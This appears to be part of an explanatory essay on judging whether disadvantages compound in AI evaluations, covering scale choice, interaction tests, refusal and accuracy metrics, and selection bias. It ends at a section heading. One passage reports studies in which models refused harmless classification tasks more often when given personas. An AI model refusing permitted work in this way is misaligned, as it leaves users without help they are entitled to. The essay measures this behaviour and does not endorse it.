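*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example of how equal changes on one scale can be unequal on another. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

An interaction is removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes the effects add exactly, and nonremovable if none does. A change of scale preserves order if a higher rate always gets a higher value, as with logarithms and log-odds. When each factor has two levels, an interaction is nonremovable if it crosses over, meaning that one factor's effect reverses direction depending on the other. VanderWeele and Knol describe a breast cancer trial in which patients under 50 with low levels of a certain hormone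 receptor did better without the drug tamoxifen, while all the other groups did better with it. This interaction is nonremovable because no order-preserving change of scale can turn the harm in that one group into a benefit.

If each disadvantage raises the error rate on its own, and the doubly disadvantaged group has the highest rate, the interaction is always removable. An evaluator could rescore the four cells of the invented table as 0 for the reference group, 4 for more educated non-native speakers, 6 for less educated native speakers and 10 for less educated non-native speakers. These scores keep the cells in order of error rate, and the two disadvantages add exactly (4 + 6 = 10). The same scores would work whether the model got 17% or 90% of the last group's questions wrong. So when both attributes do harm on their own, no error rate in the doubly disadvantaged group, however high,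 can show compounding on every possible scale.

Compounding can survive every change of scale only if at least one attribute does no harm by itself. The 2017 version of Face++ in *Gender Shades* comes close. Darker skin raised its error rate by 28.5 percentage points among women and lowered it by 0.1 points among men. This apparent crossover rests on a difference of less than one face in a few hundred photographs, so the true effect among men could easily have been slightly harmful. Wagenmakers and colleagues call interactions "borderline nonremovable" when one factor appears to have no effect in one condition. They warn that failing to find an effect doesn't prove that there is none, especially when scores are close to perfect.

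A crossover can also be evidence against compounding. Among forward-caste children in India, Muslims had a higher estimated stunting rate than Hindus, but among Scheduled Caste children, Muslims had the lower rate. The margin of error is wide, so this reversal may not be real. If it is, the two disadvantages do not compound on any order-preserving scale.

Nonremovable interactions seem to be rare. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 statistically significant interactions between two factors with two levels each in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, and classified only four as nonremovable. They also gave a questionnaire to 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, and only four of them correctly identified a removable interaction.

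There is another way to rule out every order-preserving scale, but it needs at least three levels of each attribute. These are Loftus's hypothetical numbers, relabelled as error rates:

| | Fluent English | Intermediate English | Basic English |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High education** | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| **Middle education** | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| **Low education** | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The rates rise along every row and down every column, so there is no crossover. Suppose the effects nevertheless add on some order-preserving scale, so that each cell's value is an education score plus an English score. Since 70% is more than 65%, low + intermediate must exceed middle + basic. Since 45% is more than 35%, middle + fluent must exceed high + intermediate. Adding these inequalities and cancelling shared terms gives low + fluent > high + basic. But the table has 50% for low education with fluent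 English and 55% for high education with basic English, which contradicts this inequality. Loftus calls this a failure of "double cancellation". It shows that the attributes interact on every order-preserving scale, but not that they compound.

In an audit, the error rate often matters in itself. An excess of 5 percentage points means five extra wrong answers per 100 questions, even if the excess disappears on another scale. Loftus's argument starts from the claim that "a dependent variable such as response probability is not intrinsically interesting", so it has less force in such cases. It has more force when the evaluator is making a claim about something underlying the error rate, such as the strength of a model's bias against a group.

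### A check with two numbers

Few people need a finding to hold on every conceivable scale. It would be useful, however, to know whether it holds on all the scales that people commonly use, and Shannin and Brumback prove a theorem that makes this easy to check. It concerns the ratio of bad outcomes and the ratio of good outcomes. If a second factor modifies both ratios in the same direction, it also modifies the risk difference and the odds ratio in that direction. (The same goes for two measures based on hazard rates, which describe how quickly events occur.)

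For a four-cell table, the check looks like this:

- Error measure = p11·p00/(p10·p01)
- Correct-answer measure = (1 − p10)(1 − p01)/((1 − p11)(1 − p00))

The error measure is the familiar risk-ratio measure. The correct-answer measure is the inverse of the same measure computed on correct answers, so a value above 1 again means that the doubly disadvantaged group does worse than multiplying the separate disparities would predict. If both measures are above 1, the disparities compound in percentage points, in both kinds of risk ratio and in odds ratios. If both are below 1, the disparities fall short of compounding on every one of these scales. If one is above 1 and the other below, whether the disparities compound depends on the scale.

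The odds-ratio part of the theorem is immediate, because multiplying the two measures gives the odds-ratio measure. The proof for percentage points takes only a little algebra. Let C be the interaction contrast, and let a and b be the two separate effects, as before. Then:

- The error measure is above 1 exactly when C > a·b/p00.
- The correct-answer measure is above 1 exactly when C > −a·b/(1 − p00).

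The two thresholds have opposite signs unless both are zero, so C must be positive if it is above both and negative if it is below both. When both attributes are harmful, a·b is positive, so the error measure has the higher threshold. An error measure above 1 then establishes compounding on all these scales.

In the invented table, the disparities compound on every scale if the error rate for less educated non-native speakers is above 22.4%, and on none of them if it is below 19.7%. Between those two rates, whether they compound depends on the scale.

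| Data | Error measure | Correct-answer measure | Compounds on all the usual scales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented table, 22% in the last cell | 0.98 | 1.03 | No, depends on the scale |
| Invented table, 25% in the last cell | 1.12 | 1.07 | Yes |
| Smoking and asbestos | 0.78 | 1.03 | No, depends on the scale |
| IBM face classifier, 2017 | 0.12 | 1.26 | No, depends on the scale |
| Face++ face classifier, 2017 | 6.6 | 1.44 | Yes |

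The smoking and asbestos example fails the check. The error measure is below 1 because asbestos multiplied the risk of lung cancer by less for smokers than for non-smokers. But asbestos cut the chance of avoiding lung cancer proportionally more for smokers (from 99.05% to 95.50%) than for non-smokers (from 99.89% to 99.33%), so the correct-answer measure is above 1.

Shannin and Brumback show that if all four rates are random numbers between 0% and 100%, the check fails one time in six. When they drew the rates from between 0% and 10%, some of their measures disagreed roughly 9% of the time. Real rates aren't random, as they acknowledge, so these figures only suggest that disagreement is common enough to look for. The disagreement can also be large. In their example from June 2020, people in their forties with COVID-19 were 8.3 times as likely to die in Mexico as in Italy, compared with 2.4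 times for people in their sixties. But in percentage points, the gap was bigger for those in their sixties, at 14.7 compared with 6.6.

An evaluator working from a sample needs confidence intervals as well as the two estimates. Shannin and Brumback suggest calculating intervals for both measures together and claiming agreement only if both intervals lie entirely above 1 or both lie entirely below it.

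### Errors that need both attributes

Even a finding that passes this check describes only averages. A researcher studying mechanisms may want to find individual cases in which the bad outcome occurs when both factors are present but not when only one is. Epidemiologists call this a sufficient-cause interaction. In an AI evaluation, an example would be a question that the model answers correctly for less educated native speakers and for more educated non-native speakers, but gets wrong for less educated non-native speakers.

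Epidemiologists can't observe such cases directly. A smoker who worked with asbestos either got lung cancer or didn't, and nobody can rerun that person's life without the cigarettes. They have to infer the cases from group rates, after ruling out other differences between the groups. VanderWeele and Knol give two tests:

- If neither factor ever protects anyone, a positive interaction contrast is enough: p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 > 0.
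- Without that assumption, the joint rate must exceed the sum of the two single-factor rates: p11 − p10 − p01 > 0.

The stricter test requires p11 to be larger than p10 + p01. Among people with both factors, at most p10 would have had the outcome with only one of the factors, and at most p01 with only the other. Any excess over that sum must come from people who needed both.

Subtracting p00 once more gives a still stronger test, p11 − p10 − p01 − p00 > 0. A positive result shows that some people would have the outcome with both factors but not with only one or neither. The smoking and asbestos data pass, since 4.50 − 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.11 = 2.77. Provided nothing else explains the differences between the groups, at least 2.77% of people would get lung cancer if exposed to both but not otherwise. These data therefore give strong evidence of a sufficient-cause interaction, even though they failed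 the check for agreement between scales. The invented table with 25% in the last cell compounds on all the usual scales, but 25 is less than 16 + 14, so it shows a sufficient-cause interaction only if no disadvantage ever helps the model answer correctly.

Passing these tests doesn't show that two causes act on each other. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that develops in two independent stages, each with a 1% chance. One factor doubles the chance of the first stage, and another raises the chance of the second to 5%. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither factor, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second, and 0.10% with both. These rates pass even the strongest test (0.10 − 0.02 − 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.02), although neither factor changes what the other does. Because the disease requires both stages, some people get it only when both factors are present.

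### One question under all four profiles

Unlike an epidemiologist, an evaluator can ask a model the same question four times, once for each profile, with no memory of its earlier answers. The evaluator can then see directly which questions the model gets wrong only when both disadvantages are present.

This reveals things that the four error rates conceal. Here are two invented models, each tested on the same 100 questions:

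| Users who get a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All four profiles | 10 questions | 10 questions |
| Less educated users, whatever their English | 6 | 3 |
| Non-native speakers, whatever their education | 4 | 1 |
| Everyone except the reference group | 0 | 3 |
| Only less educated non-native speakers | 0 | 3 |

Both models have the error rates of the original invented table (10%, 16%, 14% and 20%), so the excess is zero for both. But Model B gets three questions wrong only for less educated non-native speakers. Three other questions, which it gets wrong when a user has either disadvantage alone or both, cancel these out in the excess. As long as neither disadvantage ever makes a wrong answer right, the excess equals the share of questions the model gets wrong only when a user has both disadvantages, minus the share for which either disadvantage alone is enough to cause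 an error.

*HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that runs a version of this test. HInter takes an existing text and swaps words that refer to race, gender or body. It makes three versions, one for each single swap and one with both swaps, and discards any whose grammatical structure differs too much from the original's. If only the double swap changes the model's output, HInter reports a "hidden" intersectional bias.

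The researchers applied it to 18 models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now old. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and sorted legal documents by subject or outcome. Double swaps changed the output in 14.61% of cases, and 16.62% of those changes were hidden, which is about 2.4% of all double swaps.

Unlike a sufficient-cause interaction, HInter's rule counts any change, not only a change for the worse. In one published example, GPT-3.5 rated a film review as negative in its original form and with each single swap, but as positive when the review mentioned both "trans women" and "Pakistani moviegoers". It is hard to say who was harmed by that change. In another example, one of the swaps turned "so funny and cute" into "so funny and manly", which describes the film and not a person. To test for harm, an evaluator would need to know the correct output and count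 only the cases where only the double swap makes the model wrong.

A further problem is that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer once and a wrong answer the next time. Suppose every question has the error rates of the original invented table, with no excess, and the evaluator collects one answer per profile. The chance that only the less educated non-native speaker gets a wrong answer is 0.90 × 0.84 × 0.86 × 0.20, or 13%. By luck alone, about 13 questions in 100 would seem to produce errors only when both disadvantages are present. This noise averages out of the interaction contrast but not out of a count of patterns.

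Souani and colleagues turned sampling off where they could, and set Llama 2's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. This makes the answers repeatable, but it can create an interaction that isn't in the model's underlying probabilities. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model's probability of choosing the wrong one is 40% for the reference group, 47% and 48% for the groups with one disadvantage, and 55% for the group with both. The two disadvantages add 7 and 8 points separately and 15 together, so there is no interaction. Without sampling, however, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is right for the first three groups and wrong for the last. Under HInter's rule, this would count as a hidden bias. Rahul and colleagues found a similar effect in questionnaire answers, where rounding to whole points on the scale was enough to create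 interactions.

Even with sampling turned off, a model can also change its answer because of trivial changes in wording. If answers to a two-way question were random, with the same odds for every version of a text, between a quarter and a half of the changes under a double swap would count as hidden. HInter's share for the film reviews was 28%, which falls in that range and so doesn't rule out general sensitivity to wording. An evaluator would want to compare it with the share produced by swapping neutral words.

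A better approach is to leave sampling turned on and ask each question many times under each profile. This gives the evaluator four error rates per question, so the strict test can be applied to each question. If the model gets a question wrong 2% of the time with either disadvantage alone and 60% of the time with both, then at least 56% of the time the error requires both disadvantages, however the random draws are correlated across profiles.

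## How do accuracy, refusal and log-odds metrics change the answer?

In most of the examples so far, the bad outcome was a wrong answer and the reference group had an error rate of 10%. An evaluator can change both, by counting refusals as wrong answers or as a separate outcome, and by choosing harder questions, which raise every group's error rate. Either choice can create or hide an excess, even if the model stays the same.

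### Easy tests and hard tests

Suppose two disadvantages each halve the odds of a correct answer, and together they divide the odds by four. Their effects add exactly on the log-odds scale.

On an easy test, the reference group gets 95% of answers right, so its odds are 19 to 1. Either of two disadvantages alone halves the odds to 9.5 to 1, an accuracy of 90.5%, and the two together lower them to 4.75 to 1, an accuracy of 82.6%. The separate losses add up to about 9 points, but the joint loss is 3.3 points larger.

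On a hard test, the reference group gets 50% right, users with only one disadvantage get 33.3%, and users with both get 20%. The two separate losses add up to 33.3 percentage points, which is 3.3 more than the 30 points lost by users with both disadvantages. Measured in percentage points, the same penalties therefore compound on the easy test but not on the hard one.

| Reference group's accuracy | Accuracy with one disadvantage | Accuracy with both | Excess loss, in points |
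|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.1% | 5.9% | −3.7 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 20.0% | −3.3 |
| 66.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 0.0 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 69.2% | +4.4 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 82.6% | +3.3 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 96.1% | +0.9 |

This happens because accuracy can't go above 100% or below 0%. Halving the odds changes accuracy a lot in the middle of the range and very little near either end. On the easy test, the first disadvantage moves users' accuracy away from 100%, to a range where the second lowers it more. On the hard test, the first moves their accuracy towards 0%, where the second lowers it less.

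Comparisons between benchmarks, or between successive models on the same benchmark, are therefore risky. Suppose the reference group's accuracy rises from 50% to 90% to 99% over three versions of a model, and each disadvantage halves the odds of a correct answer in every version. The excess goes from −3.3 points to +4.4 and then to +0.9. The extra wrong answers in the second version are real and harm users, but they don't show that the model started to treat the combination of attributes differently. A developer who looked only at the excess might wrongly conclude that the second version introduced compounding and the third nearly removed it.

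Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor, because random guessing among four options gets 25% right. If the reference group's accuracy is 45% and each disadvantage alone lowers it to 32%, adding the losses predicts 19% for users with both. A model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer is unlikely to score that low, so the combined loss will almost certainly look smaller than the sum of the two separate losses.

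The choice of metric can also change the answer in education research. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (von Hippel and Schuetze, 2025) describes one example from first-grade reading tests. Children in poverty fell behind other children during the year when researchers counted right answers, but caught up when researchers used the same tests to estimate ability statistically.

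A similar case in psychology is the attentional blink, people's tendency to miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession. Psychologists disagreed about whether a harder first target makes the blink worse. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* surveys the experiments and finds that accuracy in the different conditions converged near 100% in every experiment that found such an interaction, and in none of the others.

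The problem also affects regression models. *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification* (Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, 2022) shows that linear models of yes-or-no outcomes produce many false interactions when the outcome's rate is far from 50%. It cites a study of depression in which genetic risk and trauma interacted significantly in a linear model but not in a logistic one. But calling these interactions false assumes that log-odds is the right scale. The linear result may be correct if the question is how many people become depressed.

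Von Hippel and Schuetze's rule of thumb is that linear and logistic models give compatible results when all the rates lie between about 20% and 80%. This is useful for large interactions but not for small ones. The rates in the hard test above are all within that range, yet the two scales still differ by 3.3 points.

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports accuracy in several languages on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Accuracy was highest when both question and response were in English, and lowest when neither was. Asking in English raised accuracy by 21.3 points when the response was also in English, but by only 11.7 points when it wasn't. Switching both out of English therefore lowered accuracy by 9.6 points less than the sum of the drops from switching each alone. This could be a floor effect, or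 it could reflect a penalty for answering in a different language from the question, which would lower accuracy most in the two mixed groups.

### Counting right answers or wrong ones

An evaluator who prefers ratios still has to choose which outcome to count. On the easy test, users with one disadvantage have 95.2% of the reference group's accuracy. Applying that reduction twice predicts 86.2% accuracy for users with both disadvantages. Their actual accuracy is 82.6%, so the disparities compound when measured by accuracy ratios.

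One disadvantage raises the error rate from 5% to 9.5%, a factor of 1.9. Applying that factor twice predicts an error rate of 18.1% for users with both disadvantages. The actual rate is 17.4%, so the disparities don't compound when measured by error ratios.

The odds-ratio measure is 1 on this test. As before, it equals the error measure times the correct-answer measure, so those two must disagree, with one above 1 and the other below it.

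Shannin and Brumback give an everyday example in which people drink tea and then take a memory test. Caffeine raises the pass rate from 70% to 90% for men and from 20% to 30% for women. By the ratio of pass rates, caffeine helps women more, with a ratio of 1.5 against 1.29 for men. By the ratio of failure rates, it helps men more, because men who drink decaf are 3 times as likely to fail as men who drink caffeine, while the ratio for women is 1.14. The problem is old in medicine, where Mindel Sheps wrote about it in *Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?*.

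### Refusal rates near zero

Refusal rates are often tiny, which makes ratios of them unstable. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 open-weight models harmless classification tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is, and counted how often the models refused. They compared prompts that assigned the model a persona, such as a Muslim or a disabled person, with prompts that didn't. Four of the models, all now old, show how differently points and ratios behave (the rates without a persona follow by subtraction):

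| Model, offensiveness task | Refusals without a persona | Refusals with a persona | Difference, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 75.0% | 87.4% | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 9.4% | 23.5% | 14.1 | 2.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.03% | 13.2% | 13.2 | about 440 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 0% | 17.3% | 17.3 | undefined |

Personas added about as many refusals in Gemma2-9B as in Llama2-13B, but the two models' ratios differ by a factor of hundreds. Gemma's ratio depends on only a few cases, as does the risk-ratio measure for IBM's face classifier. With 2 refusals per 10,000 prompts instead of 3, Gemma's ratio would be about 660.

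Comparing individual personas is harder still. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Llama3.1-8B refused 0.04% of about 30,000 prompts, or roughly 12 refusals across 15 personas. Some personas therefore had none, which leaves their log-odds undefined. Statisticians often add half an event to every cell to avoid this, but with counts this small, this correction can determine the result. The interaction contrast in percentage points is still defined, and it would correctly be close to zero.

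The opposite problem arises for Llama2-13B, which refused so often that a persona could not raise its refusal rate much further. If two attributes each raised the rate from 75% to 90%, adding the two increases would predict 105% for users with both.

### Right and wrong refusals

Those requests were harmless, so a refusal was usually a failure. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) instead asked models to write abusive or demeaning text about various groups, so a refusal protected the group. The models tended to refuse more often when the target was transgender people, Jews or Muslims than when it was men or Taoists. An evaluator who counted every refusal as a harm would wrongly conclude that the models treated transgender people worst, even though they were more likely to insult men.

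They also tested combined targets. When both groups were highly refused, as in "Mexican transgender men", the refusal rate typically fell between the rates for "Mexicans" and "transgender men". This is weak evidence about compounding because the comparison has no reference group. "Mexicans" leaves gender unspecified, so its rate isn't the rate for Mexicans who aren't transgender men.

Studies also differ in how they identify refusals. Khorramrouz and Levy classify responses that comply but add a disclaimer or an ethical warning as partial refusals, a separate category. Moving these into either of the other categories would change the rates. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This method can also flag reasonable requests for more context.

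The same response can be right on one question and wrong on another. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) tested six models on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which asks, for example, which of two people stole some merchandise. "Unknown" is correct if the text doesn't say who did it and wrong if it does. The models did so well on questions where the text doesn't say that they rarely named anyone, which left few answers in which to compare groups. This is another ceiling effect, and finding no disparity on such questions is weak evidence that none would appear on harder ones.

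### Refusals scored as failures

Many evaluators avoid these distinctions by scoring a refusal as a wrong answer. Overall accuracy is then a product:

accuracy = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy when answering

Suppose that being a non-native speaker affects only refusals, and having less education affects only the accuracy of the answers that the model gives:

| User | Refusal rate | Accuracy when answering | Overall accuracy |
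|---|---|---|---|
| More educated native speaker | 5% | 90% | 85.5% |
| More educated non-native speaker | 20% | 90% | 72.0% |
| Less educated native speaker | 5% | 70% | 66.5% |
| Less educated non-native speaker | 20% | 70% | 56.0% |

The separate losses in overall accuracy are 13.5 and 19 points, which add up to 32.5. The joint loss is 29.5 points, so overall accuracy shows an interaction of −3 points, although neither the refusal rate nor accuracy on answered questions shows one. The 3-point shortfall equals the rise in refusals times the fall in accuracy on answered questions, 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. It arises because the model would have got some of the refused questions wrong anyway, so refusing them doesn't lower overall accuracy further.

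Separate effects produced an excess instead of a shortfall in the earlier example, where one model drafts answers and another checks them, because a wrong answer needed two failures and so the error rates multiplied. Here the accuracy rates multiply, since a right answer needs two successes.

Overall accuracy can also hide compounding because it is the product of the answer rate and accuracy when answering. If the model's accuracy when answering less educated non-native speakers were 66.25% instead of 70%, their overall accuracy would be 53%, as addition predicts. The evaluator would report no excess and miss that accuracy when answering was 3.75 points lower than the separate disparities explain.

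### Leaving out the refused questions

An obvious remedy is to drop refusals and compare accuracy only on the questions that the model answered. But the model may refuse different questions for different users. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions, which the model gets right 95% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which it gets right 50% of the time. These rates are the same for everyone. The model answers every question for the reference group, but it refuses 10 of the hard questions for users with one disadvantage and 30 for users with both:

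| User | Questions refused | Correct answers out of 100 questions | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disadvantage | 0 | 77 | 77.0% |
| One disadvantage | 10 | 72 | 80.0% |
| Both disadvantages | 30 | 62 | 88.6% |

Each disadvantage alone reduces correct answers by 5, and both together reduce them by 15, so the harm compounds. But accuracy on the questions the model answers rises by 3 points with each disadvantage alone and by 11.6 with both. This metric makes the disadvantages look like compounding advantages, and the model seems most accurate for the users who get the fewest correct answers.

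This selection bias also occurs in clinical trials. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, point out that random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but if the treatment affects survival, the surviving patients can differ systematically between the groups. Giving a model the same questions for every user likewise makes the groups comparable, but refusals can undo this if the model refuses different questions for different groups.

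It is safer to count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals out of all the questions, and to look for an excess in each, than to keep only the questions that the model answered for all four kinds of user. Dropping the other questions makes the comparison fair, but in this example it would leave 60 easy questions and at most 10 hard ones, so the evaluator would learn almost nothing about hard questions.

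Selecting questions by whether the model got them right causes a similar problem. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) compares questions in standard English with versions in other dialects. Accuracy was lower on average in the dialects, and it dropped more on questions the model had answered correctly in standard English. On those questions, the drops for Singaporean and African American English ranged from 7 to 20 points on MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

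Some of that steepness comes from the filtering itself. When the evaluator keeps only questions the model answered correctly in standard English, accuracy in standard English is 100% by construction, so any change in the other dialect must be a loss. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly in either dialect, independently each time, this method would show a 20-point drop without any real disparity. The comparison on all the questions is therefore more trustworthy.

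### Three things called log-odds

In AI evaluation, log-odds can mean any of these quantities:

- The log-odds of a success rate, which an evaluator calculates from the rate in each cell.
- A coefficient in a logistic regression, which compares users who are alike on the other variables in the model.
- A difference between the log-probabilities that the language model itself assigns to two possible answers.

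Log-odds measure how strongly a model favours answer A over answer B for a single question and prompt. An evaluator can calculate them with access to the probabilities the model gives every possible next word. They can reveal a change too small to alter the answer, but equal changes in log-odds can affect users very differently. A fall from 6 to 5 lowers the probability of the right answer from 99.8% to 99.3%, which few users would notice. A fall from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers it from 62% to 38%, so the model now favours the wrong answer. Averaging the log-odds over many questions treats these two falls as the same. The average also leaves out refusals if the evaluator reads only the probabilities of the listed options.

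The group that looks worst off can change when the metric is the model's own probabilities instead of accuracy. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* also tests how well models estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The estimates were furthest from the truth for non-English questions with English responses, though a different group had the lowest accuracy.

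The first two quantities are easier to confuse because both describe observed successes and failures. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States completed customer-service tasks with an AI agent that ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference in log-odds of 0.45. A regression that adjusted for task difficulty, age, education and experience with AI gave a dialect coefficient of 0.61. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference in log-odds between dialects was 0.77 when calculated from the success rates and 1.24 in the regression.

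Differences in education or experience between the groups might explain part of this. But if the coefficients are log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, adjusting for task difficulty would tend to make them larger even if both groups had the same tasks.

Seshadri and colleagues say that the disparities compound with age, and the success rates they report point that way. The dialect gap was 8.2 points among people aged 18 to 34 and 18.7 points among those aged 55 and over, a difference of 10.5 points. Their regressions establish a dialect gap within each of the two older age groups, but not that the gap grows with age. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, with four tasks each. Even if every task were independent, the margin of error on the 10.5-point difference would be roughly 17 points either way.

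### Why odds ratios change with the mix of questions

Morris, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials*, explain the effect of adjustment with an imaginary trial. Their numbers work just as well for a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions:

| | Errors, native speakers | Errors, non-native speakers | Difference, in points | Odds ratio |
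|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hard questions | 5 | 9 | 40 | 9 |
| 10 easy questions | 1 | 5 | 40 | 9 |
| All 20 questions | 6 | 14 | 40 | 5.4 |

The odds ratio is 9 on both the hard and the easy questions but 5.4 on the whole test, so the overall figure is not an average of the other two. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. The difference in percentage points is 40 in all three cases, because a difference between averages is the average of the differences. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, notes that risk ratios are also collapsible.

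Odds ratios behave differently because the log-odds scale is curved. Daniel and colleagues explain that the curve is needed to keep every predicted rate between 0% and 100%. It also makes odds ratios non-collapsible, and this effect can be very large when questions differ greatly in difficulty. In their most striking example, the odds ratio is 10 at every level of a background variable but only about 1.6 overall.

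Both figures are correct. The 9 compares two users who ask equally difficult questions, and the 5.4 compares the two groups over the whole test. But the 5.4 depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, so with three times as many hard questions it would be 6, even if the model and its users stayed the same. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026) shows the same effect over time in simulated patients. The treatment's effect on each patient's log-odds stays constant, but the overall odds ratio rises as the patients become more alike. A benchmark's overall odds ratio could rise in the same way if its maintainers removed the easiest and hardest questions each year.

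The mix can also create an interaction. Combine the easy and hard tests from the start of this section, with equal numbers of questions from each:

| | No disadvantage | One disadvantage | Both disadvantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 95.0% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard half | 50.0% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Whole test | 72.5% | 61.9% | 51.3% |

Each disadvantage still halves the odds on every question, but on the whole test one disadvantage seems to cut the odds by only 38%, and the odds-ratio measure of interaction for errors is 0.95 instead of 1. The 3.3-percentage-point excess on the easy half and the 3.3-point shortfall on the hard half almost cancel. An evaluator who looked only at the total would correctly report that the disparities add up on the test as a whole, but would miss that they don't on either half.

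### What a product term tests

Many analysts look for compounding while adjusting for difficulty by fitting a logistic regression with a product term and checking whether its coefficient is significant. *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* (Ai and Norton, 2003) showed that this doesn't test for an interaction in probabilities, which can even have the opposite sign from the coefficient. *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* (Norton, Wang and Ai) reports that a review of 13 economics journals found 72 articles with interaction terms in such models, and none interpreted the coefficient correctly.

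For two yes-or-no attributes, they give the interaction in probabilities as a double difference:

F(β0 + β1 + β2 + β12) − F(β0 + β1) − F(β0 + β2) + F(β0)

Here F(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) turns log-odds into a probability. β0 is the reference group's log-odds of an error, β1 and β2 are the effects of the two attributes, and β12 is the coefficient of the product term. The formula is the same interaction contrast, with each rate written in terms of the regression coefficients.

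The two penalties add in log-odds on both tests, so β12 is zero on each, but the double difference is +3.3 points on the easy test and −3.3 points on the hard test. If β12 were 0.1 on the hard test, users with both disadvantages would have an error rate of 81.6%, while addition predicts 83.3%, so the double difference would be negative even though the coefficient was positive.

An evaluator who wants the excess in points can still use logistic regression. The fitted model predicts the probability of an error on each question for each of the four kinds of user. Averaging these predictions over all the questions gives four adjusted error rates, from which the evaluator can calculate the interaction contrast as usual. The contrast needs its own standard error, because the software's significance test for β12 doesn't apply to it.

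Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, defends the coefficient for some purposes. He calls an interaction "mechanical" if it comes only from the curve of the model, and "conceptual" if one variable changes the influence of another. An example of a mechanical interaction is that someone who already loves a house will probably buy it, so a better kitchen adds little to the probability of a sale, even if they care about kitchens as much as anyone. In his view, the coefficient captures only the conceptual part, and a researcher interested in that part should trust it. He also passes on an objection by the econometrician William Greene that averaging an interaction over cases where its sign differs is not very informative. In the combined test above, for example, +3.3 and −3.3 average to zero.

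Simonsohn's advice assumes that the logistic curve is the right one. Von Hippel and Schuetze describe a treatment that equally shifts a hidden quantity, such as body mass index, in two groups with the same average. If the quantity varies more in one group, the share crossing a threshold, such as the one for being overweight, can change by different amounts in the two groups. A logistic regression then shows an interaction that the hidden quantity doesn't have. Something similar could happen if a model's answers to non-native speakers varied more in quality than its answers to native speakers. A significant product term would then reflect that extra variation, even if less education lowered answer quality equally for both groups.

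## Do invented user profiles test the attributes they name?

Most audits of language models use invented users. The evaluator writes a profile for each combination of attributes, asks the model the same questions under each profile, and compares the error rates.

This design spares evaluators from having to separate effect modification from interaction, a problem epidemiologists can rarely avoid. The two coincide when the evaluator assigns both attributes at random or asks every question under every profile. Randomising only one attribute isn't enough. In VanderWeele's example, a weight-loss drug was randomised but the children chose whether to exercise.

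But the result is about descriptions, and whether it applies to less educated non-native speakers depends on how closely the descriptions resemble what these people actually type.

### What real conversations mix together

In a log of real conversations, different groups ask about different topics, at different levels of difficulty and in different styles. Any of these differences can produce an excess. Suppose a model gets 10% of everyday questions and 40% of legal questions wrong, whoever asks them. Legal questions make up none of the reference group's questions, 10% of the questions from each group with one disadvantage, and 40% from the group with both. The error rates are then 10%, 13%, 13% and 22%, an excess of 6 points, even though the model treats all users the same. Users with both disadvantages do get more wrong answers, but changing how the model responds to their schooling or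 English would not help them.

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that markers of identity in users' writing change models' medical, legal and salary advice. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, measured how large such changes are. They added the same advice questions to the end of thousands of real conversations with people who had reported their own attributes. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Salaries recommended in individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

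The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's attributes did. Models recommended lower salaries after conversations about looking for a job, which younger users have more often. They were also more likely to advise people to see a doctor after conversations about pets, which are more common among users in Europe and the Americas.

Adjusting for topic makes sense if the evaluator wants to know whether the model reacts to age itself, but it would hide part of the answer if the question is whether younger users get worse advice.

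### Asking, being judged and playing a part

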